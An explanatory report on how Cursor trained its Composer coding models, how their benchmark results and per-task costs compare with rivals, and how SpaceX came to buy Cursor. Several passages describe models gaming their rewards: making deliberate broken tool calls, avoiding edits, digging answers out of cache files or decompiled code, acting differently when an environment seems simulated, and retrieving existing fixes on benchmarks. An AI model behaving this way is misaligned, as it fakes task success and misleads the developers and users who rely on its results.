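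GRPO, a widely used method, also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor left this step out. Suppose four attempts all succeed and differ only slightly in style, with rewards of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn advantages of ±0.01 into ±1.4. When half a group fails, the same step gives successes and failures advantages of ±1, so the model would learn as much from a slight difference in style as from the difference between success and failure.

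Cursor also dropped GRPO's correction for length, which divides by the number of tokens in an attempt. This division spreads the penalty for a long failed attempt over more tokens, which can teach a model to write needlessly long outputs and so make it more expensive to run.

Cursor rewarded the model for correctness, brevity, good engineering practice and clear communication, and penalised it for things like making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal, Cursor could add further rewards to discourage that behaviour. Cassano declined to give Sequoia Capital more detail about the reward.

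Cursor found that during reinforcement learning, Composer 2's average success rate and its chance of solving a problem at least once in K attempts both rose, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which would raise the average but hardly change the chance of at least one success in K attempts. Cursor's result suggests that the model also learned to solve some problems it previously couldn't solve in K attempts.

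### Practising in a copy of Cursor

Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with the Cursor app's tools, which were backed by a separate copy of Cursor's servers. Each cluster could run hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. The setup deliberately differed from the real product in some ways, such as checking the model's tool calls more strictly.

This could improve quality and save tokens. Cassano thought that after this practice Composer would know what to do even without a prompt. A shorter prompt would lower the cost of every step, though Cursor hasn't said how much shorter Composer's prompt is.

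The copy also had to be realistic because, according to Cassano, the model could sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and would then try tricks to get a better reward.

Running so many attempts is expensive, and several of Cursor's methods made training cheaper without changing the later cost of serving users. The GPUs making attempts and those updating the model worked at the same time, so neither group waited for the other. When demand was low, Cursor also borrowed GPUs that served Composer 1.5 to customers. After each update, it sent the other clusters only the changes, which took up a few gigabytes, instead of the whole model.

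Because Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences between the two groups of GPUs could send the same token to different experts. Training would then adjust an expert that had not been used in the attempt. Cursor fixed this by recording which experts had run and, in most cases, making the training GPUs use the same ones.

### Penalising extra steps less on hard tasks

Paying by the token makes long attempts expensive, but a model that always hurries will fail at difficult work. Cursor's answer was to subtract a length penalty from the reward:

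C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort as a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor hasn't published k, q or the weights in x.

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). An effort of 3 then gets a penalty of 2, and an effort of 99 gets a penalty of 18, so 33 times the effort brings only 9 times the penalty. The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the rate at which the penalty grows with effort at each point.

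| Effort (x) | Total penalty | Slope (penalty per extra unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

Because Cursor compares attempts at the same task, the differences between penalties matter more than their size. Five units of wasted effort add 2 points to the penalty on an easy task, where effort rises from 3 to 8, but only about 0.5 on a hard task, where it rises from 99 to 104. A straight-line penalty would add the same amount in both cases, and might reward giving up early more than a long attempt with an uncertain result.

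The penalty makes tasks cheaper and shortens the wait. For example, the model learned to call several tools at once. The earlier 50-step task would take 25 steps if the model made the same calls two at a time, and the input would fall from 2.3 million tokens to 1.15 million because the harness would resend the history half as often.

Cursor found that Composer 2's sessions were about as long as those of other models. Its more recent figures, from CursorBench 3.1, show the same for Composer 2.5, which averages about 15,000 tokens and 37 steps per task. GPT-5.5 at its high setting needs about 13,000 tokens and 40 steps for a similar score, so brevity explains none of the cost difference between those two models. It explains part of the difference with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, which uses 63,000 tokens and 96 steps.

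### Summaries that the model learns to write

When a task's history exceeds the context limit, many harnesses either have a model summarise it or delete the oldest part. Both methods can lose information the agent needs later.

Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how Composer summarises its own context and practises this during reinforcement learning. When the context reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to think about what to keep and write a summary. The harness then starts a new context with the summary, the current plan and the remaining tasks, and the model continues from there. This can happen several times in one attempt.

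The reward at the end of an attempt applies to everything the model wrote during it, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out something important tends to make the attempt fail, so training makes the model less likely to write similar ones. The signal is imprecise, because a poor summary is also rewarded if the attempt succeeds anyway.

Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned alternative, whose prompt listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to preserve. The alternative condensed the history to more than 5,000 tokens on average, while Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000. In tests with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, Composer's method also halved the errors caused by condensing the history. In one task, getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about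 1,000.

Self-summarising improves quality on long tasks and lowers their cost. The 50-step task from earlier would need 8.4 million input tokens if it ran to 100 steps. If the model condensed its history to 1,000 tokens at the halfway point, the total would be about 4.8 million, including the tokens it reads to write the summary. The bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the token count, because most of the input is cached. Using the same model to write the summary also saves money, because the system has already cached the history.

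### Four-bit arithmetic

Using fewer bits for each number lowers serving cost by saving memory and speeding up the arithmetic, but the rounding can harm quality. During reinforcement learning, Cursor ran the experts' forward pass, the part of the computation that turns input into output, with four-bit numbers. Each block of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale, for an average of about 4.5 bits per number. A trillion parameters stored this way would take about 0.6 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes at the usual 16 bits.

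Cursor used this format in training to match the one used for fast inference, which means running the finished model. If the two differed, training would adjust a slightly different model from the one that made the attempts. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, happens only in training, so Cursor could use eight bits for it.

Training in the four-bit format broke down easily. Nvidia's standard version of the format made training fail, so Cursor gave each token its own additional scale. A faster but less exact method of division also made training fail, after roughly a hundred steps.

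### Learning from people using the editor

Simulated tasks don't include the programmer, so Cursor also trains Composer on how people respond to it in the editor. It first used this method for its Tab feature. Cursor says the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes rounds of training that each start with billions of tokens from real sessions. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, runs its tests and releases the new version if nothing important has got worse. A round takes about five hours, so people who used Composer through Auto could get a new version later the same day.

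A company that makes a code editor is well placed to do this because it can see whether a programmer keeps the model's change, rewrites it by hand, deletes it or complains. A company that only sells a model through an API sees the requests and the model's answers, but usually not whether the programmer kept the code. Anthropic and OpenAI can collect some of the same signals through Claude Code and Codex.

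In a comparison on Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. Response time fell by 10%. These gains are modest. A user gives the model only one attempt at a request, so there is no group of attempts to compare, which makes the signal noisier and requires very large batches. Dzhulgakov called live training the cherry on top. A model has to be good before it can start, because bad versions annoy paying customers.

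### Rewards that the model can game

A model in training learns whatever raises its reward, even when the reward doesn't measure what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from live training.

Cursor at first threw out any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

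In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits started to fall, and Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and will react badly if it isn't. That holds only as far as the reward captures what users want. In both of their examples, Cursor's engineers had to find the problem and rewrite the reward. Users would also miss some faults, such as a security hole, and an edit counts as a success if the programmer keeps it.

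### Which users' code Cursor may train on

Live training requires Cursor to collect customers' code and watch what they do with it. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on the data of customers who turn on a setting called Privacy Mode. Otherwise, it may store their code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. Turning the setting on later stops further use, but it doesn't undo training already done on the customer's code.

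Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Individual subscribers choose their own setting. Live training therefore probably draws mostly on data from individuals, even though enterprises brought in about 60% of Cursor's revenue. A model tuned to individuals may suit enterprises less well.

The sale to SpaceX gave this data a new owner. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found that the training terms were still the same on 9 September 2026, almost four weeks after the purchase closed. By then, Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Privacy Mode applies to Grok 4.5 in the editor. Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor developed for SpaceX, handles data separately.

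The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem before Grok Bot's launch in August. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX. But customers can't see where their code goes, so they have to trust the company to handle it according to its published terms.

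### What changed with Composer 2.5

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base and improved it by training it more and differently.

It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which Cursor generates instead of collecting. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase that has many tests, while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests check whether it succeeded. Composer 2 had come to solve most of its training problems, and a model learns little from a task that every attempt solves, as with the eight successful attempts above.

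The model also found workarounds for these tasks, which can let it pass every test without learning to build the feature. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor found both cases with the help of monitoring agents.

Another change gave the model more precise feedback than a single reward at the end of a long session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then finishes the task after hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor now goes back to the turn with the mistake and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Cursor then trains the model to give similar probabilities at that turn without the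 hint.

The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the model without it. According to TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026), the usual approach requires running a much larger model alongside the student to judge every step, which costs far more. The method may also lower serving cost slightly, because prompts no longer have to spell out behaviour the model has learned.

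The 85% figure for Cursor's share of the training compute comes from Cursor, which doesn't separate continued pretraining from reinforcement learning in that total. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, notes that Cursor hasn't disclosed the training data either. Because the 85% refers only to training, running the model should cost about as much per token as before.

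### Does specialising in code make a model cheaper?

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that specialising also made Composer about ten times cheaper than Opus, because it let Cursor serve a smaller model.

Composer 2 has as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, a general model, so it should cost about as much per token to run, apart from any savings from faster output and four-bit arithmetic. Kimi K2.5 already sold for less than an eighth of the price of Opus 4.6.

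Specialising can still save money indirectly. If training on code makes a mid-sized model as useful to programmers as a larger general one, Cursor can serve that model instead. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* makes this argument, and calls Composer 2 "likely smaller" than proprietary models of similar ability. Cursor can't be certain because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models.

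The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that small coding-only models used to be common, but larger models trained on everything overtook them. Cassano replied that the big laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are partly specialised too. He thinks that using less of a model's capacity for other subjects leaves more for code. That is plausible, but Cursor hasn't shown that Composer 2 got better at coding by getting worse at anything else. More training on good coding tasks might have helped just as much if the model had kept its other abilities. To find out, Cursor would have to train two copies of Kimi with the same amount of coding practice and give one of them general training as well.

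Grok 4.5 also makes specialisation look less necessary. Cursor trained it on a broader mix of data than Composer 2.5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it launched in July 2026 at $2 for input and $6 for output, when Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. A general model can therefore be sold for much less than Opus, although Grok 4.5 still costs 4 times as much as standard Composer 2.5 for input and 2.4 times as much for output.

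Prices are also a poor guide to what the models cost to run. The report compares Composer 2's cost to serve with other companies' API prices, which include a profit margin. If Alderson is right that Anthropic can serve Opus 4.6 for about a tenth of its list price, Opus costs Anthropic roughly as much per token as Composer 2 costs Cursor. Most of the tenfold price difference would then come from Anthropic's margin rather than from specialisation or anything else in Composer's training. Either way, Composer 2 saved Cursor money, because Cursor had to pay that margin to use Opus.

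Cursor hasn't published what Composer 2 cost to train or serve. If Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot used for Kimi, as Robinson's estimate implies, training would have cost about $19 million, based on the round numbers used earlier for Kimi. Reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, and the figure leaves out virtual machines, failed runs and salaries, so the actual cost was probably several times higher. Even $100 million would have been less than a sixth of the $620 million a year that a 23-point improvement in gross margin was worth to Cursor.

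## How good Composer 2 was and what a finished task cost

Cursor's main evidence that Composer 2 could replace Claude or a GPT model for its users came from CursorBench, a test Cursor wrote itself.

### Tasks from Cursor's own engineers

Cursor's engineers use its agents to change the company's own code. An internal tool called Cursor Blame can trace a finished change back to the request that led to it. Cursor collects and cleans these pairs of requests and changes, then uses the engineer's change as a reference answer, according to the essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). Another agent does the grading, so a solution can differ from the engineer's and still count as correct.

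The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two public tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. But the prompts are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests.

In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The model gets the file and the production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translates the code so that an old error carries over into the next attempt. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who runs evaluations at Cursor, describes an even shorter prompt that consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix". In another prompt, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the model will challenge them.

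The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Where there are two scores, the first is from Cursor's run and the second is from the model's developer. For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first score instead comes from the test's official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
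| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 58.2 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored about 3 points above Opus 4.6 and about 3 points below GPT-5.4. It also scored 17 points above Composer 1.5, which Cursor had released a month earlier, and 25 points above its own base model.

### Why the public scores are hard to compare

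Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real bugs from open-source projects in several programming languages. Anyone can run these tests, but the scores depend on much more than the model.

The harness makes a large difference to a model's score. The essay on CursorBench cites a test in which the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor moved Claude Opus 4.5 from another harness to Claude Code, and its score rose from 42% to 78%. On Terminal-Bench, according to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 with Claude Code and 65.4 in an optimised result that Anthropic published. Composer 2 scored 61.7, which is above the first result but below the second.

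For the scores in its launch post, Cursor averaged five runs for each model and harness. It was fairly generous to rivals, giving each the higher of its leaderboard score and its score on Cursor's infrastructure.

Another problem with GPT-5.4's lower Terminal-Bench score is that OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks, which Cursor scored as zero. The test has 89 tasks, so the refusals could have lowered the score by up to 5.6 points. If GPT-5.4 had solved those five at the same rate as the rest, its score would have been about 70 instead of 66.5. Scoring a refusal as a failure makes sense for a user who needs the job done, but it doesn't measure the model's skill.

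On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5. In Cursor's harness, though, Kimi scored 65.1. The 8.6-point gain over that score is the better measure of what the training did for Cursor's users, because both models ran in the same harness.

But Kimi lost almost 8 points in Cursor's harness, while Opus 4.6 lost only 2. Cursor's prompt for this benchmark added only "please solve this github issue" to the problem, with no instructions about writing or running tests. Kimi may have needed more guidance, or may have used Cursor's tools poorly. So some of Composer 2's gain probably came from learning to work in Cursor's harness rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. The difference doesn't matter to a Cursor subscriber, but it weakens the case that Cursor had made a much stronger model in general.

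### Cursor as author, trainer and examiner

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi was on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, where it scored 25 points higher in the same harness. It gained 14 points on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor chose the CursorBench tasks and grading method, and trained the model in the same harness on work meant to resemble its users' requests. A high CursorBench score therefore partly reflects how well the training matched the test.

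Nobody outside Cursor can check the result, because the tasks come from private code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists CursorBench scores but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* praises the method as a way for Cursor to improve its product. It gives the scores little weight as evidence of general coding ability, because they measure how well a model works with Cursor's agent.

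Cursor replies that the public tests are worse. They use old bugs from open-source projects, so the answers often end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* adds that this test hardly separates models any more, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3%, close to GPT-5's 74.9%.

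Models can also look up the answers during the test. Naman Jain, a researcher at Cursor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. In 63% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 solved at its maximum setting, it retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. With the project history sealed and internet access restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%.

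This supports Cursor's complaint about public tests, but Composer 2.5 had benefited from the leak more than Opus had. Composer 2.5 also dropped from 8th to 16th in a ranking by Superconductor, which compares coding agents, after Superconductor blocked access to solutions in the project history. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, had no contaminated runs and tied for first.

A private test can also leak. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase in that model's training data, so it left the model's CursorBench scores out of the announcement. There is no sign that this happened with Composer 2. But keeping the code private only keeps it out of other companies' training data, and the scores that most need checking are those of Cursor's own models.

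In March 2026, Cursor also published a chart meant to show that CursorBench tracks users' reactions to models better than public tests do. The chart would answer the objection well if the data on users' reactions weren't also private.

### Cost per task at list price

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* plots scores against the median "inference cost" of a CursorBench task. Composer 2 costs about as much per task as smaller models, or larger ones set to low effort, and its score is close to the best.

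Cursor doesn't say whether Composer 2's figure is its list price or what the model cost Cursor to run. Elsewhere the report compares Composer's "cost to serve" with rivals' API prices, which suggests this figure is also an internal cost. If so, the chart shows what Cursor saved, not what a customer would have paid.

A later table, for CursorBench 3.1, shows costs more clearly. Cursor (2026) multiplied the tokens each model used by that model's published prices, including those for cached input. This version of the benchmark added harder kinds of task, such as planning and code review, so Composer 2's score fell to 52.2%. The last column below divides the average cost by the share of tasks solved, so it includes the money spent on failed tasks.

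| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | $0.87 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | $1.07 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | $2.73 |
| GPT-5.5, medium (default) | 59.2% | $2.22 | $3.75 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 52.7% | $2.93 | $5.56 |
| Opus 4.8, high (default) | 58.4% | $4.41 | $7.55 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 64.8% | $11.02 | $17.01 |

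Composer 2 did about as well as Opus 4.7 at medium effort for a fifth of the cost per task, although its list price was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. It cost $0.56 per task, the same as the example session with 95% of its input cached.

These figures are probably for the standard version. Composer 2 and 2.5 used similar numbers of tokens and cost almost the same, which fits the standard price, because Cursor doubled the fast version's input and output prices between the two releases. With the default fast version, a task would have cost $0.98 to $1.68 on Composer 2 and $1.38 to $3.30 on Composer 2.5, depending on how much of the bill was cached input. GPT-5.5's cost of $2.22 falls within the Composer 2.5 range.

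Kimi K2.5 cost more per task than Composer 2, even though it produced less output, took fewer steps and had similar list prices. Less of its input was probably cached, which depends mostly on how a company hosts the model.

### When a higher score is worth the money

Dividing cost by success rate treats a failure as free apart from the tokens. In practice, someone has to notice that the model failed and then repair the code or start again. If a session costs c, the model succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the developer F, the expected cost of a task is

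c + (1 − p) × F.

The example session without caching cost $1.13 with Composer 2 and $5.75 with GPT-5.4. Taking the original CursorBench scores as success rates, GPT-5.4 is the cheaper choice only if

F > (5.75 − 1.13) / (0.639 − 0.613) ≈ $178.

Over 1,000 tasks, a developer would pay an extra $4,620 to use GPT-5.4 and avoid 26 failures. If the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, each failure would have to waste nearly two hours to justify the extra expense. A bug that reaches customers can easily cost more than that, but a developer who sees at once that the tests don't pass loses only a few minutes.

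On these numbers, Opus 4.6 is never worth using over Composer 2, because it cost more and scored lower. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus scored 2.1 points higher in Cursor's harness, so it would be worth the extra money only if a failed task cost at least about $480.

The $178 figure is based on both models using the same number of tokens, with nothing cached. The next table changes both assumptions, and its last column uses the default version of Composer 2.

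| Tokens GPT-5.4 uses, relative to Composer 2 | Nothing cached | 95% cached | 95% cached, Composer 2 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | $67 | $7 | GPT-5.4 is cheaper |
| The same | $178 | $35 | $11 |
| Twice as many | $399 | $92 | $68 |

Caching has the largest effect, lowering the break-even point to $35, or about 20 minutes at $100 an hour. With the fast default, it is only $11. So the choice between the two models was much closer than the list prices suggested, at least for anyone paying by the token.

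The result also depends heavily on the gap between the scores, which is only 2.6 points. A true gap of 1 point would raise the $178 to $462, and a gap of 5 points would lower it to $92. Cursor warns that small differences on CursorBench may not be statistically meaningful. On a test of 200 tasks, for example, the choice of tasks alone would give each score a standard error of more than 3 points.

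Composer 2's low price also makes it more affordable to retry a failed task. When nothing is cached, five Composer 2 sessions cost slightly less than one GPT-5.4 session. Retrying helps when failures are easy to spot and happen by chance, but errors that come from misinterpreting the codebase are likely to recur.

### What independent testers found

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 48 on the company's Coding Agent Index, an average of three tests. Composer 2.5 scored 62 and ranked third, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Artificial Analysis wrote that Composer 2.5 put Composer among the leading coding models, which hadn't been clear for earlier versions.

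Most of the 14-point gain came from one test, a set of hard problems from SWE-bench Pro, where Composer 2.5's score rose from 12% to 47%. It gained only 2 and 3 points on the other two tests. Jain caught models looking up answers on SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis may have blocked this in its own runs, but the jump is large enough to warrant caution.

By August 2026, a set of coding problems called DeepSWE had replaced the SWE-bench Pro problems in the index. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at every task and counts only complete successes. The models below all ran in Cursor's command-line harness, which removes one of the main difficulties with the public scores. The figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build*.

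| Model | Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench | Questions about code | Tokens per task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% | 3.0 million | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 37 | 17% | 66% | 28% | 4.0 million | $1.55 |
| Composer 2.5 | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% | 3.6 million | $0.08 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 45 | 32% | 71% | 34% | 5.7 million | $2.68 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% | 4.0 million | $2.01 |

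Composer 2 was almost level with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench but solved none of the DeepSWE problems. Overall it trailed GPT-5.4 by 10 points, compared with 2.6 on CursorBench, even though GPT-5.4 was running at only medium effort. Composer 2.5 caught up with GPT-5.4 on both new and old problems, so a good part of its improvement was real.

The costs reported for Composer are too low to match list prices. Composer 2 used 3 million tokens per task. Even if all of them had been cached input, the cheapest kind, they would have cost $0.60 at Cursor's price of $0.20 per million, which is 15 times the reported $0.04. The same calculation gives at least $1.00 for GPT-5.4, consistent with its reported $1.55.

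Artificial Analysis probably left out the charge for cached input when it priced Composer. In May it reported that the fast version of Composer 2.5 cost about six times as much per task as the standard one, which matches the ratio between their input and output prices. But cached input costs only two and a half times as much on the fast version, so including it would have lowered the ratio.

Artificial Analysis put Composer 2.5 at 10 to 60 times cheaper than its highest-scoring rivals, a widely repeated figure that Cursor quotes on its product page. It was based on costs per task of $0.07 for the standard version and $0.44 for the fast version, against $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. With cached input included, August's token counts imply at least $0.72 for the standard version and $2.10 for the fast version. The standard version would then be about 6 times cheaper than those rivals,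 and the fast version, which is the default, about twice as cheap.

With a corrected cost of about $0.60 for Composer 2, and the index scores as success rates, GPT-5.4 pays for itself once a failure costs more than

(1.55 − 0.60) / (0.37 − 0.27) ≈ $10.

Using the reported $0.04 would give $15. Either figure is far below $178, mainly because the gap in success rates is much wider. Composer 2 would still have saved money on routine work that both models could do, but its low price was worth little on hard problems like those in DeepSWE.

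### Composer against the models of late 2026

Cursor has made CursorBench harder several times, and Composer 2.5's ranking has fallen with each version. On version 3.2, in July 2026, it scored 56.1% at $0.44 per task, while the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 70.5%. Version 4.0 added long tasks in areas such as investigation, design and managing running jobs. On that version, Composer 2.5 solved 27.7% of tasks at $0.68 per task, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), which keeps dated copies of Cursor's results. It ranked 51st of 58 entries, though many entries were the same models at different effort settings.

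Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that list in mid-November, solving 60.4% at $9.22 per task. It costs over 13 times as much as Composer 2.5 but succeeds more than twice as often, so it is the better choice if a failure costs more than about $26.

The small models that undercut Composer 2.5 on list price can also match or beat its scores. On version 4.0 of the test, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 33.0% at $0.44 per task, which is better and cheaper than Composer 2.5. Cursor's current table covers version 4.1 and includes no Composer model. It lists Haiku 5.5 at 27.8% for $0.08 per task on its lowest effort setting and 37.5% for $0.31 on high. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the scores of models on both lists differ by four points or less. On its lowest setting, Haiku 5.5 can therefore probably match Composer 2.5 for about an eighth of the cost.

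In December 2026, Cursor's product page still compared Composer 2.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using scores from CursorBench 3.1.

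## Whether Cursor became less dependent after Composer 2

Cursor invested in its own models partly to rely less on its suppliers. SpaceX owned Cursor within five months of Composer 2's release, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor.

### How a shortage of GPUs led to a buyer

Each version of Composer took more computing power to train than the last. Cursor used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, then added continued pretraining for Composer 2. When it announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, Cursor wrote that every increase had produced a noticeably better model. It said it had wanted to scale up training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute".

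Cursor could have tried to rent the GPUs itself. It was negotiating to raise about $2 billion. Spending all of that would rent about 57,000 GPUs for a year at $4 an hour, the round figure used earlier. Cursor's gross margin had only just risen above zero, so it had little profit to add. Capacity was also scarce, and even Anthropic ran short that spring.

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, said it had computing capacity equivalent to a million H100s, Nvidia's top AI chip until 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Renting that much capacity at the same hourly rate would cost $35 billion a year. Cursor needed only a small part of that capacity, and SiliconANGLE cites a Business Insider report that SpaceX planned to give it tens of thousands of GPUs to train Composer 2.5.

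SpaceX lacked programmers who used its models. In mid-2026, Cursor told Gergely that Grok, like Google's Gemini, saw very little use on Cursor's platform. Cursor had plenty of programmers as users. A company profile by Amplifying reports that Cursor said in June it served 60% of the Fortune 500.

The April deal therefore went beyond renting out GPUs. It combined a $10 billion collaboration with an option for SpaceX to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. The option bound only Cursor, which had already accepted a price, so SpaceX could see how the joint work went before deciding whether to buy. Cursor also dropped its funding round because of the deal, giving up the most obvious way to pay for more computing while staying independent.

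SpaceX doesn't always ask for ownership in return for computing capacity. Anthropic rents capacity from it and remains a separate company. But Anthropic's revenue was by then perhaps ten times Cursor's, so it could pay with money. Cursor's most valuable assets were its users, their data and its training team, and SpaceX could get full control of those only by buying the company.

### From partnership to ownership

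SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in mid-June, days after its own shares began trading. According to Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, it paid in stock, which had risen from $135 to more than $200 a share. That share price valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion, so the $60 billion purchase cost about 2.3% of SpaceX's value.

By then the two companies had been training a model together for several months. Cassano had hoped that Cursor's next models would not start from an open-source base, and SpaceX's GPUs made training one from scratch realistic. The joint model came out on 8 July as Grok 4.5. Axios reported that it was available on all Cursor plans at launch, though not yet in the EU. Elon Musk called it "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper.

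If that description was right, Grok 4.5 could replace Claude on harder work than Composer could. Cursor also no longer needed Moonshot AI for the base of its strongest in-house model. But Grok 4.5 carried SpaceX's brand, and Cursor did not control it alone.

Cursor's billing treated Grok as an in-house model before SpaceX owned Cursor. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), Cursor had renamed its two usage allowances by 22 July. "Cursor Models" covered Auto, Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, and "Other Models" covered everything from outside companies. Grok was also exempt from the per-token fee that business customers pay on outside models.

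SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. As a first example, it cited Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, which it said matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a composite of nine benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Cursor was no longer short of GPUs, but SpaceX now decided how many it got.

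### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November as the shutoff date. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it had picked the latest end date it could and was giving the maximum notice the contract provided. The shutoff date falls exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the cancellation period was probably 90 days, although OpenAI didn't give its length. If so, OpenAI had little time to see how SpaceX behaved before losing the right to cancel on these grounds.

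OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited two precedents: after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and earlier in 2026 Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

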